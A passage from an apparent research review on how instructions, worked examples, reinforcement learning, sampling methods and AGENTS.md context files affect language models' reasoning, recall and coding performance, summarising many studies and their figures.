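Priming can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts stated in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference is probably because models invent more facts when a question is hard. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, false facts still went with fewer correct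 answers, but the difference was smaller.

An instruction can help a model recall facts without stating any. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four models that already reasoned before answering. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 0.8 points on average. On a set of maths problems, three of the four models did slightly worse with the same instruction, perhaps because their training had already taught them to reason well about maths.

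Ma and Hewitt also trained one of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Training on TriviaQA can't have taught it many of the answers to Natural Questions, so it had probably become better at retrieving what it already knew. Its reasoning didn't look any better to the researchers, but in many cases it reached the right answer sooner.

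### What reinforcement learning brings out

Ma and Hewitt's method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is also a standard way to improve reasoning in maths and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model may learn new ways to reason or make better use of those it already has.

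Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

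A base model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time. If training raises this to 50% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1% to 25%. But pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, even though it can solve only one of the two problems.

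Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although this check covered only two problems.

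With so many attempts, a model could get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right. They found a valid line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is almost useless because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

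They conclude that this kind of training doesn't give models fundamentally new reasoning abilities. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did improve pass@k at every number of attempts tested, but those solutions can contain methods the smaller model didn't already have.

### Getting a base model to reason without training

If base models already contain the solutions, a better way of choosing their output might replace some of the training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by favouring complete answers that the base model considers probable. They aim to choose each answer x with probability proportional to

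p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions differs from making the model favour probable tokens at each step. Suppose opening A leads to one possible solution, with a probability of 0.40, and opening B leads to two, with 0.30 each. B is the more probable opening, at 0.60, so sharpening only the choice of opening with α = 4 makes the model choose B 84% of the time. Sharpening whole solutions with the same α makes it choose A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most probable single solution.

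Nobody can list all possible answers to a maths problem, so Karan and Du approximate sampling from the sharpened distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It is more likely to keep the new version if that version is more probable under the sharpened distribution, with a correction for how likely the model is to produce each version. After several rounds, the program extends the answer and repeats the process.

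Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and beat it on a programming test that the reinforcement learning hadn't targeted. The method uses no training or answer key, but it needs much more computation for each answer.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, the method raised the base version of Qwen3 4B from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On recent AIME problems, the method gave no consistent improvement. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and the method left more of the AIME answers unfinished, so a higher limit might have helped.

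They also combined the two models. The base model wrote the solution, except where the trained model's most probable next token differed from its own. At those points, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's token. The table shows results on 120 AIME problems:

| How the answer was written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
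| Base model, with the trained model's choices at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually started its responses with the word "Alright", which accounted for 35% of the improvement from training. The word contains no information about the problem, so it can only have helped the base model use knowledge already stored in its parameters. The size of the effect is uncertain because "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

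The base model wrote about 96% of the combined solutions, but that share may overstate how much of the necessary skill it already had. Each borrowed token changes what the base model writes next, and much of the skill may lie in choosing those tokens. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's own most probable token at the same kinds of points, after the same opening, accuracy was only 14.7%. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

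With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore useful even on problems it rarely solved by itself. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that training created new reasoning, since the combination differs from both models.

### Evidence for new skills

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can go further. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a post-trained Qwen3 model solved none of the problems in one artificial family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, it solved all 100 test problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar claim from the ProRL study, that prolonged training can let a model solve problems that the base model fails to solve despite extensive sampling.

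A language model gives almost any text some probability, so whether it "already contains" a solution is a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do, which lets it combine them into solutions it didn't produce before. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed in 36% of attempts. The model could already do each step before training, but 128 attempts at the full solution would almost certainly all have failed.

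This also explains why the base model's initial ability matters. A model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from, unless its trainers also reward partial progress or begin with easier problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training mostly makes success more reliable where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limits of the base model's ability. The short training programs that greatly improved base models' scores on school maths are consistent with the conclusion about reliability.

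### Reminders that contain nothing new

An instruction or explanation can improve a model's answer even when the model already had the information. Suppose a model has stored the road distance from Addis Ababa to Dessie but doesn't produce it when asked for the travel time. Telling it that the road is 400 km long would help, even though this repeats what it has stored. Mentioning that Dessie is on the road north to Mekelle might also help, by making the stored distance easier to retrieve.

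One way to tell a reminder from new information is to replace the user's text with text the model writes. If the model's own text helps as much, the parameters probably already contained the needed information. The fact lists in *Thinking to Recall* passed a test of this kind, but a haulage firm's private rule would fail it because the model could not write the rule without being told it.

A model that thinks before answering can generate many of its own reminders, so reminders from a user should add less. Accurate user reminders could still help with the 11–12% of facts that frontier models failed to recall even with thinking.

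## Explanations and worked reasoning added to few-shot examples

A demonstration can give only an answer or also the reasoning behind it. Suppose that Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. How many are left? Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, put problems like this into few-shot prompts with different kinds of reasoning. Here are four versions, slightly reworded:

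| Demonstration | Text after the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 39. |
| Valid reasoning | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. |
| Invalid reasoning | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. Since 10 + 35 = 45, they have 45 − 6 = 39 left. |
| Irrelevant reasoning | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches and is now 29, so it has to grow 50 − 29 = 21 more. |

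A prompt contains several demonstrations of one kind and ends with a new problem, which the model tends to answer in the same style.

An explanation might give a rule, such as what counts as "neutral" in e-SNLI, point to the relevant part of the input, or state a missing fact, such as a car's average speed on the road to Dessie. It might also show only a format. For a model that can already add, the valid answer about the chocolates just shows that it should write out the steps. That alone can raise the score, because a model that has written 32 + 42 = 74 can use the 74 in its next step. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought.

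### Uneven gains in 2022

Hase and Bansal's finetuned models gained almost nothing from explanations. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in prompts helped, but only for large models. They compared these explanations with control texts, such as scrambled explanations and true statements that explained nothing. Real explanations helped their largest model more than the controls did, so the extra text alone can't account for the benefit.

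Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found less consistent gains with four models and three tasks. In the first task, an artificial passage contains facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the model has to say who hangs out with a student. The passage contains everything the model needs, so an explanation can only show which facts to combine. The other tasks were e-SNLI and a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs added. The table gives accuracy without explanations and with an explanation before each answer:

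| Model | Linked facts | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 40.5 → 29.6 | 49.7 → 52.6 | 44.0 → 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 → 47.1 | 49.1 → 54.1 | 43.3 → 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 → 58.5 | 53.2 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 → 86.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 69.1 → 75.6 |

Only text-davinci-002 improved on all three tasks. OpenAI hadn't published how this model differed from InstructGPT, so the results don't show why only this model did.

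The position of the explanations also mattered. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT fell to 41.8% when the explanations came before the answers but rose to 59.4% when they came after. The explanations were the same, but when they came first, the model had to write its own before choosing a label, and a bad one could lead to a wrong label. On the linked facts, only 72.8% of InstructGPT's explanations agreed with the passage, compared with 91.6% of those from text-davinci-002. Whether explanations help therefore depends partly on how well the model can write them.

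### Invalid reasoning

If demonstrations teach a model how to reason, invalid ones should do harm. Wang, Min and colleagues tested this on 800 GSM8K problems:

| Demonstrations | PaLM (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid reasoning | 37.0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 31.8 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
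| Steps in the wrong order | 24.1 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 16.4 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Wang, Min and colleagues report that invalid reasoning kept over 80% of text-davinci-002's performance. But the model scored 15.4% with answers only, so a fairer measure is the share of the improvement that remained:

(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 73%.

The share was 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003. When text-davinci-002 got a problem right with invalid demonstrations in its prompt, its reasoning was almost always valid, so it can't have learned that reasoning from the demonstrations. PaLM had only been pretrained, so pretraining can evidently supply much of this ability, which the demonstrations then prompt the model to use.

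The invalid demonstrations still contained useful information. They used the numbers from the problem, stayed on its subject and ended with the right answer. When the demonstrations contained irrelevant reasoning, text-davinci-002 did worse than when they gave only answers, and it often wrote about unrelated things, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

Flan-PaLM's training had included written reasoning for this kind of problem. Any reasoning in the demonstrations, even irrelevant reasoning about Patricia's hair, roughly tripled its score, so for this model the explanations only prompted a chain of thought. Wang, Min and colleagues note a drawback for users who wanted the model to imitate the reasoning in the examples, since it would have ignored them and reasoned in its usual way.

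### When an instruction replaces the examples

If worked examples mainly show a model that it should reason in steps, an instruction to do so should make them redundant. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. They used instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They told the model in every prompt to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and they added worked examples to some of the prompts.

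The prompt without examples generally did best after Cheng and colleagues corrected a scoring error on GSM8K. The scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, and it misread many boxed answers from models that had seen no examples, which made the examples seem to help. Llama 3.1 8B got about 86% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right either way, with 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight. For the two Qwen2.5 models tested with different numbers of examples, the few gains were only about 0.2 points. On MATH, nearly all the prompts with examples did worse than the prompt without them.

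Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B did improve with examples. The corrected scoring removed the advantage of a familiar answer format, so these models probably benefited from the reasoning itself.

To test whether the examples were too simple for stronger models, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The new examples generally worked better than the old ones. With six from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5 72B scored slightly higher on MATH than it did with no examples. In most other cases, the new examples still gave no advantage over using none.

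A further test used examples in which the words were shuffled, or half or all of them were replaced with "XXX". Accuracy changed little in most cases, and Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. Every prompt kept the instruction to reason step by step.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. It gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

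There are several possible reasons why examples don't help. The models may already know how to solve the problems, so examples can only show them a format. Post-training may have made them ignore examples, or they may have memorised the test problems. Cheng and colleagues' scoring correction isolates the effect of format, but their spoiled examples can't show whether a model ignores the examples or reads them and has no use for them.

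### Good examples that do harm

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models problems from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each problem, they retrieved similar ones, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, to use as examples. One example lowered accuracy on AIME by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The models can't have been ignoring the examples, because then their scores wouldn't have changed.

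Unfamiliar reasoning can't fully explain the drop, since two of the five models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Wang, Liang and colleagues think the models confused similar problems. In one case, a model took the example's rule against choosing two adjacent items and applied it to a new problem that only prohibited choosing three in a row.

Another case is less convincing because Wang, Liang and colleagues treat a correct conclusion as a mistake copied from the example. The new problem was about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct because the eight digits add up to 36, and the number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums are equal.

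The models then compared the two problems, wrote down what was useful in the example, and solved the new problem without seeing the example again. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 34% without examples to 48%. A version with an extra round of revision raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score by 12 points. The procedure uses more computation than answering directly, but it also beat other methods that use extra computation. The examples therefore seem to contain something useful that the models didn't extract when the examples were simply in the prompt.

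### Many worked examples

Chung, Liu and colleagues found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) that reasoning models can benefit from many more worked examples in the prompt. On geometry problems from MATH, Qwen3 14B scored 66.2% with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. Models without reasoning training were less stable, and even Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse as the number of examples grew.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a few examples hurt performance on AIME. The experiment included no prompt without examples, so it can't show whether 16 were better than none. The two studies also chose examples differently. Wang, Liang and colleagues picked the most similar problems, while Chung and colleagues usually didn't select by similarity. When they did, similar problems helped with classification, but for reasoning they were worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, because problems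 that look alike may need different methods.

To see whether the models used the explanations, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but gave all the examples the explanation belonging to the first one:

| Model | Explanations | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Matching | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | The same one for all | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Matching | 66.2% | 73.1% |
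| Qwen3 14B | The same one for all | 67.0% | 70.6% |

They conclude that with 128 examples the models learn procedures from the explanations. But most of the smaller model's improvement, and about half of the larger model's, remained when the explanations didn't match. The larger model scored 2.5 points higher with matching explanations than with non-matching ones, but reordering the same 128 examples could change its score by as much, so the difference is weak evidence that it had learned new methods.

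Explanations that a model wrote itself usually worked better than those from the dataset or a stronger model, even when some of its own ended in wrong answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. It must come from putting what the model already has into a form it can use, as with the facts that a model recalls for itself.

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, did not improve on geometry beyond 16 examples, scoring 76.0% with 16 and 75.8% with 128. On DetectiveQA, a set of questions about long detective stories, its score rose from 80.5% to 85.7%.

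### Do strong models ignore examples?

Cheng and colleagues argue that models ignore the examples in their prompts, partly because Qwen2.5 7B gave them little attention. But attention is only a rough guide, since a few attention heads can carry the information about a task. The paper's error counts for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest otherwise. The model got only 91 problems wrong both with and without examples, and each condition had another 91 or 92 errors that the other did not. The examples therefore affected many of its answers without making it more accurate overall.

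A better test uses tasks on which the models still have something to learn. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* includes results on ProverQA, a set of logic problems. Here are the scores on its hardest level:

| Model | No examples | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% |
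| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B, which gained little or nothing from examples in maths, gained 16 points here, so its post-training hadn't made it ignore examples in general. The newer models gained less or lost a little, perhaps because they could already solve more of the problems. The study didn't test examples that gave only answers, so part of the gain may come from the format or the labels.

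Newer models can also use examples that come without explanations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested models on artificial graphs whose points were named after fruit. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1 Terra got more than 80% right after 32 examples. Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily remove this ability. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did as well with examples as the ordinary version.

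A general tendency to ignore examples is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement in maths, given the results on logic and graphs. Models do sometimes overlook or misapply information in a prompt, though, and *CL-bench* (2026) describes such cases with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT models.

It is harder to say where the models learned the mathematical methods. Cheng and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and post-training contained a lot of written reasoning, but they tested only post-trained models. DeepSeek reports that its base model's pretraining data included a great deal of maths and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models generally do better on MATH-500 when the worked examples contain longer reasoning. So examples can still matter before post-training, though partly because they get a base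 model to answer properly. The developers leave examples out on harder problems, since they can limit how long a model reasons.

### Problems the model has seen before

Examples would also be redundant if a model had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the text exactly:

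| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 54.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math 7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, although the missing part usually contained information it needed, so it had almost certainly seen many of the problems during training. This contamination of training data with test problems is a real concern for Cheng and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5.

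It probably isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B completed few MATH-500 problems, yet examples didn't help it, at least on GSM8K. In January 2025, before that year's AIME, DeepSeek released the two models trained on its solutions, and examples didn't help them on the new AIME problems. However, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds signs of both MATH and GSM8K in the training data of other models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which Cheng and colleagues also used. Those signs disappeared in a version of GSM8K that redefined the arithmetic operators.

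*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) points out that a model can give a memorised answer without working it out, so it should do nearly as well without a chain of thought. A model that needs the chain of thought but not the examples more likely knows the method. The cleanest test would compare prompts with and without examples on newly generated problems, such as the random calculations created by Wu and colleagues.

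### Where examples and explanations still help

Explanations help more when a model can reason well but doesn't know which evidence matters. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) gave models examples of patients with explanations of their disease risk. The average ROC-AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.648 with these examples, up from 0.563 with an instruction to reason. In Qwen3 8B's dementia predictions, the share of responses that mentioned neurological signs or delirium rose from 13% to 80%. The model probably knew that these conditions are linked to dementia, but without the examples it relied more on general risks such as high blood pressure. The test didn't include examples without explanations, so the labels may have provided some of the benefit.

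DeepSeek-R1 can benefit from examples, although its developers advise against them. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. Examples may help here because a review doesn't state how its author distinguishes four stars from five, whereas a maths problem contains what a capable model needs to solve it.

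## When instructions still tell the model something it lacks

Like examples of how reviewers award stars, some instructions supply information that a model can't work out from the input or from anything it learned in pretraining. The cases differ in what is missing:

| What the model lacks | Example |
|---|---|
| Which of several readings the user means | Sort sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" into two groups. Does the animal matter, or the outdoor place? |
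| A convention that contradicts the usual one | A software project still uses a popular library, but its developers want no new code to use it. |
| A private or recent fact | A drone company's software requires an airspace request before every launch. |
| A whole system | Translate into Kalamang, a language with almost no text on the web. |

With the ambiguous sentences, the model only has to choose between two tasks it can already do, but to translate into Kalamang, it has to learn words and grammar from the prompt.

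### Choosing between readings

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built six simple tasks in which every sentence has two features, such as an animal and an outdoor place, but only one determines the label, X or Y. An informative instruction specifies that feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise." An uninformative instruction replaces "an animal" with "[category withheld]".

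Each prompt also contained one example of each label, which wasn't enough to reveal the relevant feature. With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models got about half the answers right, about what guessing would give. With the informative one, people scored 100% on all but one task, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models did much worse, including the largest GPT-3 base model and smaller models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Only large models with that extra training could reliably use the missing information when the instruction supplied it.

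When the relevant feature was negation, people scored 100% even without being told the category, perhaps because a "not" stands out to a human reader. The models showed no such preference, so a model may still need an instruction that seems too obvious to write down.

Examples can also settle the question. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of separating them, so n examples leave the task ambiguous with probability

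(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

That is about 6% after five examples, when an ideal learner would hardly need the instruction. With up to 20 examples, text-davinci-002 did better than people, but every model fell well short of the ideal. Tamkin and colleagues also finetuned ordinary language models on ambiguous examples, which made them much better at resolving new ambiguities, while finetuning on unambiguous examples didn't have this effect.

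Tong and colleagues' test with countries and sports showed that newer models also need unambiguous examples. A better model may predict more accurately what users usually want, but a particular user can still want something else.

### Conventions that contradict the usual one

Unlike an ambiguous request, an unusual convention can lead a model to make the wrong choice with high confidence. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied context files such as AGENTS.md, where developers write standing guidance for coding agents. Their sample file includes the rule "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it." Moment is a once-popular JavaScript library for handling dates. A model will have seen it often in pretraining, and a project halfway through replacing it will still use it in many places. Both the pretraining and the existing code therefore make the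 agent more likely to import it.

Rules like this are fairly common. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which, and checked them against the code and its history. The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) when developers wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian explain that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has. No agent could infer the intended architecture from code that contradicts it.

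The same conflict can make the rule harder to follow, much as the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" interfere with flipped labels. In projects with such rules, 0.29% of commits with traces of an agent broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits. With only 14 violations in total, the difference could be chance. The study also had no comparison without the rules, so it doesn't show how often agents would have broken them without being given them.

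### Facts that pretraining cannot supply

*CL-bench* tests this kind of information on a larger scale. Experts wrote 500 documents, called contexts, that contain everything a model needs for the 1,899 accompanying tasks. They invented some of the content, such as the law of a fictional country, and altered some real content, such as scientific definitions. The rest came from obscure or very recent material, including manuals for new products. The model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it lacked the information.

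With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. All ten models date from 2025, so these figures don't show what the strongest current models can do.

The scoring is also strict, because a response has to meet every criterion for its task and the average task has 16.6. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 0.92^16.6 ≈ 25% of the tasks. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model can use most of a context correctly and still score low.

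In one task, a user of a fictional drone company's software wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and asks the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function because it wasn't in the documentation. But the alternative it wrote left out the drone's number, its destination and the airspace request that the documentation requires. The response met two of the four criteria.

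Such failures were typical. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3% of its errors and misapplied it in 61.5%, often doing both in the same answer. More reasoning raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It solved over 40% of the tasks that required applying written laws and regulations, but only 18.1% of those that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment. New information is apparently easier to use when the context states it as an explicit rule.

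A follow-up in July 2026, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, traced 95.5% of the tasks' requirements to the task or context, mostly to explicit statements. The models still failed to use this information, and twelve methods for helping models with long contexts did little better than simply giving them the whole text.

*CLBench-V* (2026) extends this kind of test to documents with images, charts and maps. It separately tests whether models can find evidence in the context, apply new information, and learn new knowledge, which is the hardest of the three. The best overall score among six recent models was 0.2847. InternVL3.5 did best at finding evidence and learning new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus did best at applying new information.

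### A language from one grammar book

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives a linguist's grammar book for Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, and has to translate between Kalamang and English. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate from a description of a language. But the book also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations, and the model could have learned mostly from those.

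Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book. The scores are chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation in characters and words:

| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
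| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book but gave nearly all of its benefit. The explanations alone also helped a lot, but this may be because they mention Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the explanations add no significant benefit beyond these extra words.

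Grammatical information can still be useful. A gloss labels each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical function, so it is a compact grammatical analysis. Adding glosses to the same set of sentences raised the score for translating into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, though the score for translating into English stayed about the same. Gemini apparently gained more from grammar attached to examples than from grammar explained in prose. The test used 100 sentences and a model from 2024, and newer models may get more from the prose.

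Aycock and colleagues also asked Gemini to write the glosses, a task to which grammar is more directly relevant. It labelled 21.0% of word parts correctly with the explanations alone and 45.4% with the translated examples. Adding a list of the language's features, such as its word order, raised this to 46.1%, but the test had only 447 words, so that difference is too small to mean much.

Gemini had probably seen both Nepali and Guarani in pretraining. Its score for translating into Nepali was 42.5 with no material and 42.6 with a whole grammar book, so the book was redundant. Its score for translating into Guarani fell from 26.6 to 22.2 with the book. A few example sentences chosen to match the words of each input raised the Guarani score to 29.2, so Gemini still lacked something about Guarani that it didn't get from the book.

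### What context files add for coding agents

Coding agents are a practical test because developers now write context files for tens of thousands of projects. Three studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether the files help:

| Study | Agents | Tasks | Result with developers' files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues, January | Codex | 124 small changes in 10 projects | Median time fell by 28.6%; correctness not measured |
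| Gloaguen and colleagues, February | Codex with two models, Claude Code, Qwen Code | 138 tasks in 12 projects | Success rose by 2.4%, which could be chance; cost rose by about 19% |
| Khatri, July | Claude Code, Codex | 17 tasks in 3 projects | No detectable effect on success |

(The February paper gives 19% as the largest rise in cost, but in its table of results that is the average across the four agents.)

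Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, ran Codex on each task with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median total token count, which consists mostly of text the agent reads, hardly changed. They checked 50 of the results to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, but didn't test whether the code worked. They suggest that the files saved time by describing the project's structure, so the agent had less to explore.

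Gloaguen and colleagues tested this idea by counting the steps an agent took before it first opened a file that the real solution had changed. Context files didn't meaningfully reduce this number, although most of them contained an overview of the project. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, because it searched for context files it had already received and then reread them. The overviews were more likely redundant than wrong. An agent can list the folders itself, and Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of the references to files and folders in such documents are real errors.

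The agents did follow other parts of the files, such as the advice to use uv. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the advice about testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task on their own benchmark, with little change in success rate.

Model-written files had slightly lowered success rates, by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another. In a further experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, and the model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' own files. The models had written their files while the documentation was still available, so the files preserved information that the agents could no longer find elsewhere. An instruction can therefore be redundant because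 the agent can open a file with the same content, even if the model's parameters contain nothing about it.

Khatri estimates that the context file changes correctness by less than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, in either direction. The study was small, so these bounds are less certain than they appear. Khatri also reran two tasks that agents had narrowly failed, and the context file never turned a consistent failure into a success. On one of them, Claude Code passed two of three attempts without the file and one of three with it.

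Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagree because they used different agents, and the tasks on which a file could make a difference vary from agent to agent. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a model closely related to the one in the January study.

The studies measured different things, and an agent can finish sooner without being right more often. The conflict over effort is harder to resolve, since agents produced less output in one study and took more steps in another. The files' contents may explain this. Lulla and colleagues kept only files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose, and chose changes of at most 100 lines. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't select files by content, and their tasks changed 119 lines on average and as many as 1,973. Advice to test thoroughly can make an agent work longer,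 while a warning that the full test suite takes 20 minutes can save it time. None of the studies varied the developers' files in this way, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Guidance that a model writes for itself

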